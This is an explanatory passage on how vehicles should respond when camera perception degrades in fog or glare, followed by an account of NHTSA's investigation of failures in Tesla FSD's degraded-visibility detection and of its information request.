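Slowing down is usually the best first response because it shortens the distance at which the detector has to work. On a wet road, the earlier braking formula gives a distance of 33 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 20 km/h. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a pedestrian's contrast falls to 14% of its original value at 33 metres, but only to about 60% at 9 metres. Slowing down may therefore bring the detector back within conditions it can handle, though a test has to confirm that.

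Handing over to the driver takes longer. In the 3 seconds that Pai allows an attentive pilot, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres, and a driver who has been looking at a phone may need more. A handover makes most sense when the driver can see better than the camera, for example when mud covers the lens. In thick fog the driver may see little more than the camera does, so the car should slow down before it hands over.

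Switching to another sensor works only if that sensor has passed testing in the same conditions. A thermal camera may cope with darkness or fine fog, but not with heavy rain. The system should also switch to a detector that uses only thermal images, because a detector trained on visible and thermal images together can perform badly when one of them goes blank.

A car should stop only as a last resort, because a stationary vehicle in fog endangers the traffic behind it. A harbour crane or a warehouse robot can often stop safely at once, while a drone has to land or return. The plan should also specify when normal operation resumes. A car that speeds up after one clear image may alternate between 20 and 50 km/h in patchy fog.

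### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of monitor. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

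NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for review. The alleged defect is a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, which makes them joint failures in the terms of the worked example.

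The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate because NHTSA has not published how far these cars drove in fog or glare with FSD engaged, or how often the system warned drivers correctly. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary phase, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also noted Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

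Most of Tesla's detailed response is secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of its first answers, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, arguing that competitors would benefit from them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Outsiders therefore can't check Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine.

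NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, is close to a list of what a monitor requirement should contain. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obstructed, how soon an alert follows, and how long the driver then has before the system disengages. It also requests counts of correct, missed and unnecessary triggers, the distances at which the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare, and the conditions the system cannot recognise.

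Other requests concern the trade-off between missed and needless warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any evidence of the effect on drivers. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more. The letter also quotes public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to be ready to take over in fog.

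Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the crashes, the driver alerts and an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". An engineering analysis can lead to a recall or be closed without one. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to still be open, and NHTSA has announced neither outcome.
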